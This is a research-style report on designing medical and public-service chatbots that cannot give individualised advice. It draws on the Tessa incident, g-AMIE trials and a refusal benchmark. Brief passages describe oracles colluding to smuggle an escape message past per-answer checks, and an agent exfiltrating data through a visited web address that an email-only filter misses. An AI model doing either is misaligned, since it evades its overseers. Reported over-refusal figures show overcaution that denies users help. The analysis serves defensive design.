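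Short answers are a good defence against manipulation, which usually takes some explaining, but a poor one against individualised advice. Answering "Yes" to "Do I have an ulcer?" breaks the medical constraint with a single bit of information. A medical assistant's list of permitted answers therefore needs entries that mean the same thing whatever the patient has asked, such as "A doctor will answer this question today".

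Answers that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But even if every entry in $L$ is safe, some pairs in $L \times L$ may not be, and if both oracles have escape as a goal, each could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, and giving each oracle no stake in later answers.

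An advice system can produce such combinations by accident. With 32 approved replies, there are about $10^{15}$ possible sequences of ten, far more than any doctor could read. The series of general questions about ulcers and reflux that gets past a filter would also get past this list.

### Tessa

A list of approved replies originally protected users of Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, but this protection was later lost. Researchers at several universities wrote Tessa's script. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* how they reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and corrected the replies that went wrong.

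The most common problem was that Tessa's replies didn't fit unexpected comments. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user, when asked to name a small healthy-eating goal, proposed not eating, and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. A clinician might have approved either reply on its own, since the harm came from combining it with the user's comment. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, but acknowledged that the new reply to the second user still didn't address the plan not to eat.

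Part of Tessa's matching was done by software that sorted comments into positive, negative and unsure, and once mistook "No, sorry" for agreement. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based. That is fair, but a sorting error could only make Tessa send the wrong approved sentence, whereas a model that writes its own replies can send one that nobody has approved.

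The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Later that year Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added generated answers. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called the change a "systems upgrade" that included an "enhanced question and answer feature", according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). The scripted Tessa had answered many questions with "I don't yet know how to answer that", which frustrated users but kept it from saying anything harmful in reply.

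In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Tessa soon recommended a calorie limit and a weekly weight-loss target. Maxwell sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down less than 24 hours later.

Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said Cass had never told the charity about it and NEDA would not have approved it. In *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she told TheWrap that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". She also quoted Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to determine how "a closed system" had delivered the weight loss advice. If that quotation is accurate, even Rauws, the vendor's chief executive, did not at first connect the advice with the upgrade.

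In October 2022, before the upgrade came to light, the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa had urged her to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws told Michigan Public that this text was pre-scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. Both could be right if someone else had added to the script. A list of approved answers protects users only while the people who approved it control what is added to it.

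The scripted Tessa needed no rule against dieting advice because its designers had never written any such advice into the script. NEDA had a policy against it, but as far as the reporting shows, only the script enforced that policy in the software. When Cass let a model write replies, that enforcement disappeared, and an engineer comparing the two versions would have found no deleted rule. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the new feature drew on authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers, but neither safeguard forbids dieting advice.

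A deployer should therefore write down what each structural feature prevents, even when the rule seems obvious. For Tessa, the entry might have been: *No reply may recommend losing weight or restricting food. This holds because every reply comes from the approved script.* The deployer can then turn the entry into test questions about dieting, and require the vendor to run them and ask permission before changing how the system produces replies.

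A system's safety record also needs to start again after such a change. Thompson said that NEDA had seen nothing like Maxwell's exchange among 5,289 users, according to a VentureBeat report in the AI Incident Database. Presumably many of them had used the scripted version, so their experience was poor evidence of its replacement's safety.

### Approved sources

In a system restricted to approved sources, a search tool finds relevant passages in a library chosen by the deployer, and the model writes its reply from them. This restriction is easy to enforce inside the tool, which rejects any request outside its limits, however the model phrases it. Safin and Balta (2026) call this tool fencing in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*.

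Limiting retrieval to approved sources does not control what the model writes. The model may add something it learned in training, or apply a general passage to the patient. If an approved leaflet says that stomach ulcers often hurt after meals, the model can cite the leaflet and still make a diagnosis by writing, "Your pain comes after meals, so this is probably an ulcer."

A source can also harm some readers even though it is right for others. Standard guidance on cutting calories may suit much of the public, but it was dangerous for people who came to an eating-disorder charity. Somebody therefore has to approve each document for the people who will read it, even when the publisher is authoritative.

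A stricter design shows the passages word for word, with no text from the model. This turns the library into a long list of approved answers. As with Tessa, an approved answer may not fit, because the search may return a sound passage about the wrong condition.

### Output that a program can check

The system can also require the model to fill in a form. For a patient's history, the fields might be the site of the pain (from a list of ten), its duration in weeks (a number), and whether it gets worse after meals (yes, no or unknown). A program rejects anything else. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, a paper from Snap, describes a system that checks every output against a definition of the allowed fields and values. If an output fails, the system repairs it or asks the model to try again.

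The framework's example shows that a form can admit output it is meant to exclude. An agent that reviews computer code must not return remarks such as "The code looks fine to me!" But its form has two text fields, a link and a review, and nothing prevents the agent from entering that remark as the review. Similarly, a system filling in a medical form could enter a diagnosis in a "notes" box.

Without free text, the model can send only combinations of permitted values, but it can still choose the wrong ones. If the patient says that eating makes the pain worse and the model records "no", the form is still valid, but the physician reads a false history.

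### Rice's theorem and the two boundaries

Each of these constructions restricts what the system can produce. McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that some such restriction is unavoidable because no check on behaviour can be complete. McCann describes one boundary around what a system can do and another around what its rules cover. The two usually differ, so the system has some abilities that no rule governs, and some rules concern abilities it doesn't have. For example, suppose an agent can query a database, send emails and browse the web, but a filter checks only its emails for sensitive data. The agent can still leak the data by putting it in a web address and visiting that address.

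McCann argues that more checks on behaviour can't fully close this gap because of a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no procedure can always tell correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property of what it does. The theorem covers any such property that some programs have and others lack, but it doesn't cover properties of how the code is written.

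No checker can always determine whether a program will ever print a diagnosis. For any program $P$, we can build a new one that runs $P$ silently and, if $P$ finishes, prints "You have an ulcer." The new program prints a diagnosis exactly when $P$ finishes, so a checker that always worked could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

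McCann's alternative is to prevent programs from acting directly. A program can only issue a request, such as "send this email", and a separate component decides whether to carry it out. That component checks only whether the request has the right form and permissions, which an algorithm can always determine, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

The argument is good for agents that run arbitrary code or move money, but less of it applies to advice. A filter on an advice system judges one finished reply, not every possible program. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ replies of 100 tokens. That is far too many to check one by one, but the number is finite, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a correct verdict on each. McCann lists the failure of content filters among the theorem's consequences, but then acknowledges that filters avoid the theorem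 by checking one output at a time. McCann then argues instead that properties such as "harmful" have no formal definition for ordinary language. That is true, and the three medical students had the same difficulty with "individualised advice", but a deployer can't use it to work out how many breaches a filter will miss.

The other difficulty is that an advice system's effect is the text it sends. A program can tell "read the balance" from "transfer the money" by the form of the request, whereas a leaflet and a diagnosis both arrive as "send this text to the patient". The architecture can guarantee that every message passes through the check, but the check still has to assess what the message says. McCann accepts this limit, confines the claim to effects, and adds that a structurally governed system with a bad policy will carry out that policy exactly as written.

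A deployer can get some of the guarantee back by giving different kinds of message different forms. If the only possible requests are "send approved reply 17" and "send the message this physician signed", a program can again decide whether to allow a request from its form alone. But the system then can't send any other message, even a useful one.

McCann's boundaries are also a good reason to list every route by which words reach the patient. A hospital may send reminders and emails, and show patients their records on a website. If the website displays the case note as soon as the system files it, the patient reads an unsigned diagnosis even though the gate on messages works. Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for a check that nothing can bypass.

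Even the scripted Tessa could give responses from outside its script, because the company's wider platform had its own functions that reacted to keywords. When a user wrote that conversations criticising their body were only hurting them, the platform's crisis function flagged this as a risk of self-harm and asked about suicide. Chan and colleagues report that the conversation then looped until the user gave up. The team later switched off the functions that the programme didn't need, but kept the crisis function because it might catch a real emergency.

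### Giving unsafe replies zero probability

To give unsafe actions zero probability, the Auton framework relies on rules $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that the deployer supplies, each of which returns 1 for an acceptable action and 0 for any other. The safe set $C$ contains the actions that pass every rule. If $\pi_{\text{raw}}(a)$ is the probability that the model would choose action $a$, the system uses

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{raw}}(a)}{\sum_{x \in C} \pi_{\text{raw}}(x)} \quad \text{for } a \in C,$$

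and zero for everything else. In practice, it does this while the model writes, by ruling out any next token that would lead to an unsafe result.

This works well for database commands, where the safe set might contain only commands that read data and the system can rule out the word that begins a deletion. No English word marks advice in the same way, since "ulcer" can appear in a general leaflet as well as in a forbidden diagnosis. The system would need a rule that returns 1 for general information and 0 for individualised advice, and the same rule would make a perfect filter. The architecture reliably excludes only the advice that the rule recognises.

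An imperfect rule can make this method worse than a filter. Suppose that, for one question, the model would write an obvious diagnosis 90% of the time, a harmless reply 8% of the time, and subtle advice 2% of the time, and that the rule misses the subtle advice.

| Method | Subtle advice | Harmless reply | Fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that substitutes a refusal | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Zero probability for whatever the rule catches | 20% | 80% | 0% |

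When the system removes the obvious diagnoses, it scales up the probability of every remaining reply, including prohibited advice the rule missed. If obvious diagnoses made up 90% of the probability, harmless replies and missed breaches both become ten times as likely. The same happens if the system discards each flagged reply and generates another until one passes. The effect is small if the model rarely breaches the constraint. With obvious diagnoses at 5%, the remaining probabilities rise by only about a twentieth. Good instructions to the model therefore matter even with this method. For questions that are very likely to produce a diagnosis, a fixed refusal is safer.

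### Tactics for regulated settings

Safin and Balta, of the German research institute fortiss, describe six ways to adjust how much a system does without human involvement and how much it can access or change. They write about agents in regulated settings, so the medical examples in the table were added for this report.

| Tactic | How it works | In a patient-facing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Work always stops at a set step for a person | A physician signs every diagnosis |
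| Escalation | The system calls a person when it reaches its limits | A nurse takes over when a history contradicts itself |
| Delegation | A specialised agent handles a well-defined subtask | A separate agent writes the summary |
| Tool provisioning | The deployer grants or removes tools | The assistant has no access to prescriptions |
| Tool fencing | A tool rejects requests outside its limits | The search tool opens only approved leaflets |
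| Write staging | Changes wait as drafts until someone commits them | Messages wait unsent until a physician signs |

The framework's central principle is that a system needs tighter limits on what it can do when people check it less. It ranks those abilities on five levels, from a model that only reasons and drafts to an agent that makes changes that are hard to undo. This ranking places advice too low. A chatbot that only talks would sit near the bottom, where the framework allows a lot of independence, yet the chatbot at the Sichuan hospital changed prescriptions and tests through words alone. A deployer can't take back a message a patient has read, so an advice system should treat sending one as a change that is hard to undo.

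In one of Safin and Balta's two worked examples, a public office uses agents to sort incoming documents and email each to the responsible unit. At first, the design could include a checkpoint at which an expert confirmed every decision. As the classifier improved, the designers dropped the checkpoint and sent experts only the items on which the classifier had low confidence. They also decided against write staging, partly because the human recipients could correct errors. This safeguard is weaker for medical advice, because a patient often can't recognize a wrong diagnosis, whereas an official will probably notice another department's invoice. Experts also wouldn't review errors that the classifier made with high confidence.

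The other example is a system that matches people's projects with public funding. A model first turns each programme's written criteria into rules that a computer can run, and no person approves each rule. Applicants then describe their projects, correct the system's summary, and see which programmes fit. If the model turned "founded less than three years ago" into "more than three years ago", the code would run correctly but apply the wrong rule to everyone. Applicants could correct their own details but would have little reason to suspect the rule.

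A medical gate has the same weakness. If the history-taker leaves the patient's black stools out of its summary, the physician may sign a sensible plan for a less serious illness. The patient knows what she reported, which is another reason to have her confirm the summary. Safin and Balta call their tactics illustrative and leave open whether the tactics work beyond these two settings.

### How much usefulness the restrictions cost

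The clearest comparison comes from the makers of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot. In *Safety and User Experience*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a scripted version or one with generated text for two weeks. When the chatbot summarised a user's problem, users confirmed that it had understood them 98% of the time with the generative version and 69% with the scripted one. Yet average satisfaction was almost the same, at 23.5 and 24 respectively. People may tolerate a chatbot's misunderstandings if the exercise that follows still helps, but a physician who relies on a medical history can't tolerate such errors.

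The generative version tightly restricted the conversation. One classifier kept messages about self-harm or violence away from the model, and another redirected users who went off topic. The model had to put its output in a set format, and software checked the result for banned words. After the trial, the researchers reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found no diagnosis or medical advice. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%. The reviewers also worked for the company. And because the chatbot led users through set exercises, few users had a reason to press for a diagnosis.

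These results suggest that a deployer can recover much of the lost understanding by letting a model interpret what people write while tightly limiting its replies. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* reports that the company behind Wysa, another mental-health chatbot that began with scripts, now describes its design as "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework".

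Most chatbots for eating disorders are still scripted. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* attributes this to the medical risks and to the publicity around cases like Tessa. The scripted chatbot in that trial still produced small to moderate improvements in people waiting for treatment. Users of JEM, a scripted chatbot in Australia and Canada, also reported high satisfaction in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*. Scripts seem to have the fewest drawbacks in programmes like these, where the designers know in advance what they want to teach. They may not cover the questions of a patient with an unexplained pain.

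## A medical intake assistant that may not give medical advice

A scripted chatbot can't follow up on a complaint its designers didn't foresee. g-AMIE, the Google system behind the running example, instead has a model write the questions. It uses all three levels to keep individualised advice out of the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues built it on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, and in July 2025 reported a test with actors as patients.

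### One consultation, from greeting to signature

One scenario in that test closely matches the running example. Amy Zhang, aged 47, has a burning stomach that gets worse after meals, and the correct diagnosis is a peptic ulcer.

The dialogue agent begins by asking the patient about her complaint, history and medicines. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what she has said and decides whether to keep asking. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, or reaches a limit on turns, it enters a second phase and tests that list. At every turn, the system adds the latest list and summary to the agent's instructions so that its next question can help distinguish an ulcer from acid reflux, for example. The agent's instructions therefore contain diagnoses it may not share with the patient. Keeping the list in a separate model would make a leak less likely, but the agent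 could not use the list to choose questions.

In the last phase, the agent presents its summary, asks whether it has missed anything, takes final questions and explains that a physician will see the conversation. At this point Amy mentioned that her vomit had twice looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. The agent replied that this "can be a sign of something significant" and added it to her information. When she asked about tests, it said a doctor would review her case and she would get instructions by email. The guardrail agent checks every such reply before the patient sees it.

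After the chat, another agent writes a SOAP note, a case note with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), possible diagnoses with reasons (assessment), and next steps (plan). It writes the subjective and objective parts first, then uses them and the transcript to write the assessment and plan. The software restricts most of the note to a fixed set of fields, and the agent enters "N/A" where the transcript has no information. The draft message to the patient has no fixed fields, because the designers wanted a natural and sympathetic tone.

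Ten outpatient physicians helped design the overseeing physician's screen, which shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. Amy's physician sent the message after adding that Amy should go straight to hospital if the vomiting came back before her appointment, especially with blood or severe pain.

This addition shows that the constraint can delay urgent advice. "Go to hospital now" is a recommendation tailored to one patient, so the assistant may not say it during the chat, and a patient who may be bleeding has to wait until a physician opens her file. A real service would need an exception for emergencies and would have to test how reliably the assistant used it. In the study, g-AMIE and the clinicians it was compared with all missed some cases that needed urgent care, and adding a referral to urgent care was one of the overseeing physicians' common edits.

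### What still holds when one part fails

| Part | Level | What it does for the constraint | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue agent's instructions | Task | Define the job as taking a history | The guardrail agent can still catch advice in the chat |
| Guardrail agent | Interface | Rewrites replies that contain advice | Only the dialogue agent's instructions protect the chat |
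| Case note | Architecture | Gives the diagnosis a place outside the chat | The physician can compare the note with the transcript |
| Physician's authorisation | Architecture | Holds back the diagnosis and plan until a physician signs | Nothing else checks the final message |

The chat and the final message have separate protections, and neither can make up for a failure in the other. Once the patient has read advice in the chat, even a careful physician can't take it back. A perfect guardrail agent doesn't help if the physician signs the final message carelessly, because that message has to contain a diagnosis.

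The chat's two protections are also less independent than they appear in the table. Both run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a remark that the dialogue agent fails to recognise as advice may get past the guardrail agent too. If the guardrail agent's third and last revision still contains advice, the deployer has to decide what the patient sees, and a fixed text would be the safe choice.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the guardrail agent's judgement separately, on dialogue turns that medical students had labelled. With 11 of those turns as examples in its prompt, the model agreed with the labels on 95.96% of the others. The dialogues averaged 13 turns, so at that rate it would misjudge about one turn in every two consultations. Some of those mistakes would be false alarms, which would only cause an unnecessary rewrite, but the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them from missed advice. The figure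 is also probably slightly too high, because the labels came from the two students who agreed most and the researchers had tuned the prompt on the same set of dialogues.

### The test with patient actors

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of US clinicians who worked under the same rule. One group was 20 primary care physicians with a median of 4.5 years of experience. The other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who treat patients themselves but in many places need a physician's supervision. The study was a randomised crossover with 60 scenarios. In each, the same actor had three text consultations, one with g-AMIE and one with a clinician from each group. The actors knew they would get no diagnosis during the chat, but their scripts had them raise concerns and ask questions, including about what was wrong.

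The clinicians wrote their own notes and patient messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed all the cases without knowing whether a clinician or g-AMIE had handled them, and 19 other physicians rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Consultations that definitely contained it | 0% | 5% | 15% |
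| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Overall result after review rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

g-AMIE fell short of a clean rating in six of its 60 consultations, but the rater never found definite advice in them. The physicians fell short in 17, nine of them definite, and some gave as many as four pieces of advice in one conversation. With only 60 consultations, g-AMIE's true rate of clean ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%, and its rate of definite breaches could be as high as 5%. Only one rater judged each consultation, on a question that had divided the medical students.

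Keeping to the rule didn't make g-AMIE worse at interviewing patients. Each scenario listed ten warning signs that an examiner might want covered, and g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of them, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so the gap probably overstates the difference in quality. But the raters also scored g-AMIE's history-taking higher on every aspect they assessed. A Gemini model scored the leading diagnoses in the table, and the human raters reached the same ranking when they judged the full lists of possible diagnoses.

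g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did (12.5%, against 21% and 14.3%). One note left out a pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have had no reason to object, so the transcript beside it is an important part of the gate.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time physicians needed for a complete text consultation in an earlier Google study. This 40% saving is a rough estimate because it comes from comparing two studies. It might be smaller against an ordinary spoken consultation, since typing is slow. Reviews of g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer.

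### Why the physicians broke the rule

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that physicians are used to practising independently and giving advice when they see fit. Medical schools also teach students to tie each question to a possible diagnosis, while nursing education puts more weight on the patient's own experience. Nobody had trained the participants to hold back a diagnosis or to consult by text.

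Reasoning towards a diagnosis can't be the whole explanation, because g-AMIE does that too. One of its agents reasons about the illness and another checks the wording, whereas the physicians had to do both at once and nobody checked their replies before the patient read them. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants had no checker either, but they kept to the rule about as well as g-AMIE. So people can follow the rule without a checker, at least when it conflicts less with how they usually work.

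Some of the physicians' breaches were probably good medicine. The physician who told a pregnant patient that blood work was on order acted as a competent doctor would, and broke the rule only because another physician was supposed to decide first. Such a rule is hard to follow by willpower because it forbids a normal step in doing the job well. The same is true for a model that has learned to be helpful by answering questions. In both cases, it seems safer to have something other than the physician or model talking to the patient enforce the rule.

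That matters when a nurse or physician can take over a difficult chat. If the constraint still applies after the handover, the hospital should expect the clinician to break it more often than the assistant did, unless the clinician's replies go through the same check. It may be more sensible to let a qualified person give the advice and record that they did.

The comparison has other limits. Actors aren't worried about an illness, so they may give up sooner than real patients. The clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way and might have done better with practice, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a measure of the clinicians' ability. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The study tested only the complete system against the clinicians, so it can't show whether the dialogue agent would have followed the rule as well without the guardrail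 agent.

### What a physician's signature adds

The overseeing physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. The decline may partly be regression to the mean, since g-AMIE's drafts were better than the clinicians' to begin with and had more room to get worse. Independent raters thought the physician had edited the patient message inappropriately in 43.3% of cases.

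The edits did improve g-AMIE's follow-up recommendations, and the researchers found that physicians consistently corrected invented details. Additions like the hospital warning in Amy's message also counted for little in the ratings, though such a warning could matter more to a patient than the order of a list of diagnoses. In interviews, physicians said editing was mentally demanding. Besides sending the message or asking for a follow-up, they wanted other options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

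The signature ensures that a licensed physician has authorised the advice, which is what the constraint requires, but it doesn't make the advice right.

Even attentive physicians sometimes defer to a machine, a tendency known as automation bias. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. After answering, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer.

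Most of these reversals happened when the physician judged that at least one citation supported the wrong answer. In those cases, physicians kept their own correct answer only 8 times out of 23, compared with 23 out of 25 when no citation seemed to support the wrong one. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. But a g-AMIE note gives reasons for each diagnosis, taken from the patient's own account, and those reasons could reassure a physician in the same way. Explanations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

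*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate counts every assessment, including those where the AI was right. Counted the same way, the 17 dermatology cases are about 2% of 736 decisions, although they are 35% of the cases where the mistake was possible. Time pressure didn't make the pathology experts' reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

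For a hospital, the 35% is the more useful kind of number. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a wrong diagnosis, and physicians working alone would have diagnosed 60 of those cases correctly. If they resist wrong advice as often as the dermatology physicians did overall, they stop about 39 of the wrong drafts and sign and send the other 61. If every wrong draft comes with convincing reasons, they stop about 21 and send 79.

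The real figures could be worse, because the dermatology physicians had written down their own answer before they saw the system's. A physician who opens a g-AMIE case sees the draft diagnosis alongside the transcript, without having first recorded an answer. The software could hide the draft until the physician has read the transcript and entered a leading diagnosis. This would use up some of the time saved, and there is little evidence that the order matters. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. A hospital could test how reliable its physicians' sign-off is by putting cases with known errors in the queue and counting how many they catch.

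### AMIE with real patients

Google relaxed the constraint in its first study with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version ended the chat by naming possible diagnoses and, if the patient asked, next steps, with clear disclaimers that these were matters to discuss with a clinician. Under the definition in the running example, that is individualised advice even with the disclaimers. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced on 8 October that The Lancet had published the study.

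The researchers had a physician watch every chat live by video link instead of forbidding advice. The physician could stop the chat if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked. The physicians stopped no chats but, according to Brodeur and colleagues, spoke up three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the Lancet version, reports one hallucination and five clinical clarifications.

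Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could be almost 3%, and the patients were relatively low-risk. The clinic had screened out emergencies, and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental-health complaints. The supervising physician also spoke to each patient straight after the chat and corrected any errors. The study therefore provides little evidence of what people would do if they had to rely on AMIE's list alone.

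That list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases but put it first in only 56%. A patient who took the top entry as the answer would often have been wrong, which is a good reason to have someone qualified explain the list. Mentioning a possible diagnosis can also do harm. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one clinician rated a chat as somewhat harmful, fearing that the mention of lymphoma had made the patient anxious.

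Clinicians were meant to read the transcript before the patient's appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had the chance, partly because staff had to send transcripts by email. In g-AMIE's design, a delay like that would have held up the patient's message, but the Boston patients had already seen the possible diagnoses. When clinicians did read the transcript, they thought in 25 of 44 cases that the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did.

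The timing of human review thus makes a large practical difference. g-AMIE's physician reads the advice before the patient does, so the patient waits. Boston's supervisors could step in immediately, but each chat occupied a physician from beginning to end, which loses the physician time that g-AMIE was designed to save. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at Alan Health, a telehealth company, where a general practitioner must rate every reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. A patient may read a bad reply before the doctor does, but probably won't have acted on it for long by the time the doctor corrects it.

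The Boston study had no comparison group. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a controlled trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, that will compare Google's AI with standard practice. Google says it has launched the study but doesn't appear to have published results yet, and in August 2026 it still described AMIE as a research system. Even a favourable result might not show whether withholding a diagnosis protects patients. To test that, a trial would have to let AMIE name possible diagnoses to some patients and make the others wait for a physician.

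## Experiments that compare the levels directly

To find out how much each level contributes, an experimenter has to keep the model the same and change where the constraint sits. Few experiments do this cleanly. The largest attempt, from Flinders University, uses real models, while another simulates a purchasing department.

### The Flinders study

*The Harness Is the Contract* (Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 146 questions about South Australian public services, including court procedure, housing, mental-health crises and bushfire preparation. The benchmark labels 16 of the questions as ones to refuse and 14 as ones to refer to a person. The models ranged from small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and each answered every question under four conditions.

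| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Model only | The question and a general system prompt |
| Generic retrieval | The question, passages with a similar meaning, and a prompt about using them |
| Hybrid retrieval | The same, with keyword search and re-ranking to improve the choice of passages |
| Harness | Passages from an approved registry, rules selected for the question, and a required answer format |

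The harness has three parts. The first is a "policy gate", about 80 lines of code that read labels attached to the question, such as its subject and risk level, and add matching rules to the system prompt. For example, if a question is close to legal advice, the gate adds a rule against personalised legal advice. This is nearly the running example, but in another profession. Five rules apply to every question, including one to prefer a limited answer to a refusal. The second part is a registry of 951 government sources. The third is a "response contract", which requires the model to fill in eight fields, such as whether it is refusing and whether a person should review the reply. A program then reads those fields.

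| Condition | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Spread (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 1.4% | 97.3% | 95.9 |
| Generic retrieval | 2.1% | 39.7% | 37.7 |
| Hybrid retrieval | 2.1% | 37.0% | 34.9 |
| Harness | 6.8% | 28.8% | 21.9 |

The correct refusal rate was 11%, but without the harness, Opus refused almost everything and GPT-5.4-mini refused almost nothing. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the architecture around a model, and that a regulator should therefore specify the harness and treat the model as replaceable.

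The spread is weak support for this. It depends only on the two most extreme models, and without Opus's model-only result it starts at 58.2 points. About 82% of the narrowing (64% without that Opus result) happened under hybrid retrieval, before the harness was added. The spread would also be zero if ten models all refused the same 20 harmless questions.

### Why Opus stopped refusing harmless questions

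None of the 56 low-risk questions called for a refusal. Opus refused 52 of them (92.9%) on its own and none with the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 30 on its own and 5 with the harness.

Much of this improvement probably came from giving the model documents to read. Over all 146 questions, Opus refused 142 on its own and 24 with the harness, a drop of 118. No model refused more than 54 under hybrid retrieval, so Opus's refusals fell by at least 88 without the harness. Many of the questions needed details from a particular South Australian document, and a careful model without that document has good reason to say it can't confirm the answer.

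Such a reply may even have counted as a refusal, because in the model-only condition the scoring program searched for phrases like "I cannot" and "not able to". A reply that began "I cannot confirm this year's fee" and then explained how to apply would count as a refusal. With the harness, the program instead read the model's own yes-or-no refusal field, so the same reply could count as an answer. Of the model-only replies scored as refusals, 64% directed the user to a service or helpline and 42% contained other helpful context, which suggests that many were cautious answers.

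Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge this difference in scoring. They expect the fall in harmless refusals to remain in a recount that uses only the phrase search, but they haven't reported one. Scoring is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 52 to zero. However, the harness also included a standing instruction to prefer limited answers to refusals, which a deployer could add to any system prompt.

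### What the F1 scores measure

To measure whether models refused the right questions, the researchers used F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of the 16 questions calling for refusal that it refused. If a model makes $n$ refusals and $c$ of them are correct, then $P = c/n$, $R = c/16$, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{n+16}.$$

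On its own, Opus refused all 16 of these questions and 126 others, for an F1 score of $32/158 = 0.20$. With the harness, it refused the same 16 and only 8 others, for an F1 score of $32/40 = 0.80$. The counts in this table follow in the same way from the published refusal rates and F1 scores.

| Model | F1, alone → harness | Correct refusals (of 16) | Wrong refusals (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.20 → 0.80 | 16 → 16 | 126 → 8 |
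| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.25 → 0.45 | 13 → 13 | 74 → 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.00 → 0.65 | 0 → 15 | 5 → 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.36 → 0.87 | 10 → 13 | 29 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 → 0.72 | 6 → 14 | 8 → 9 |
| Phi-4 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 13 → 10 | 22 → 12 |

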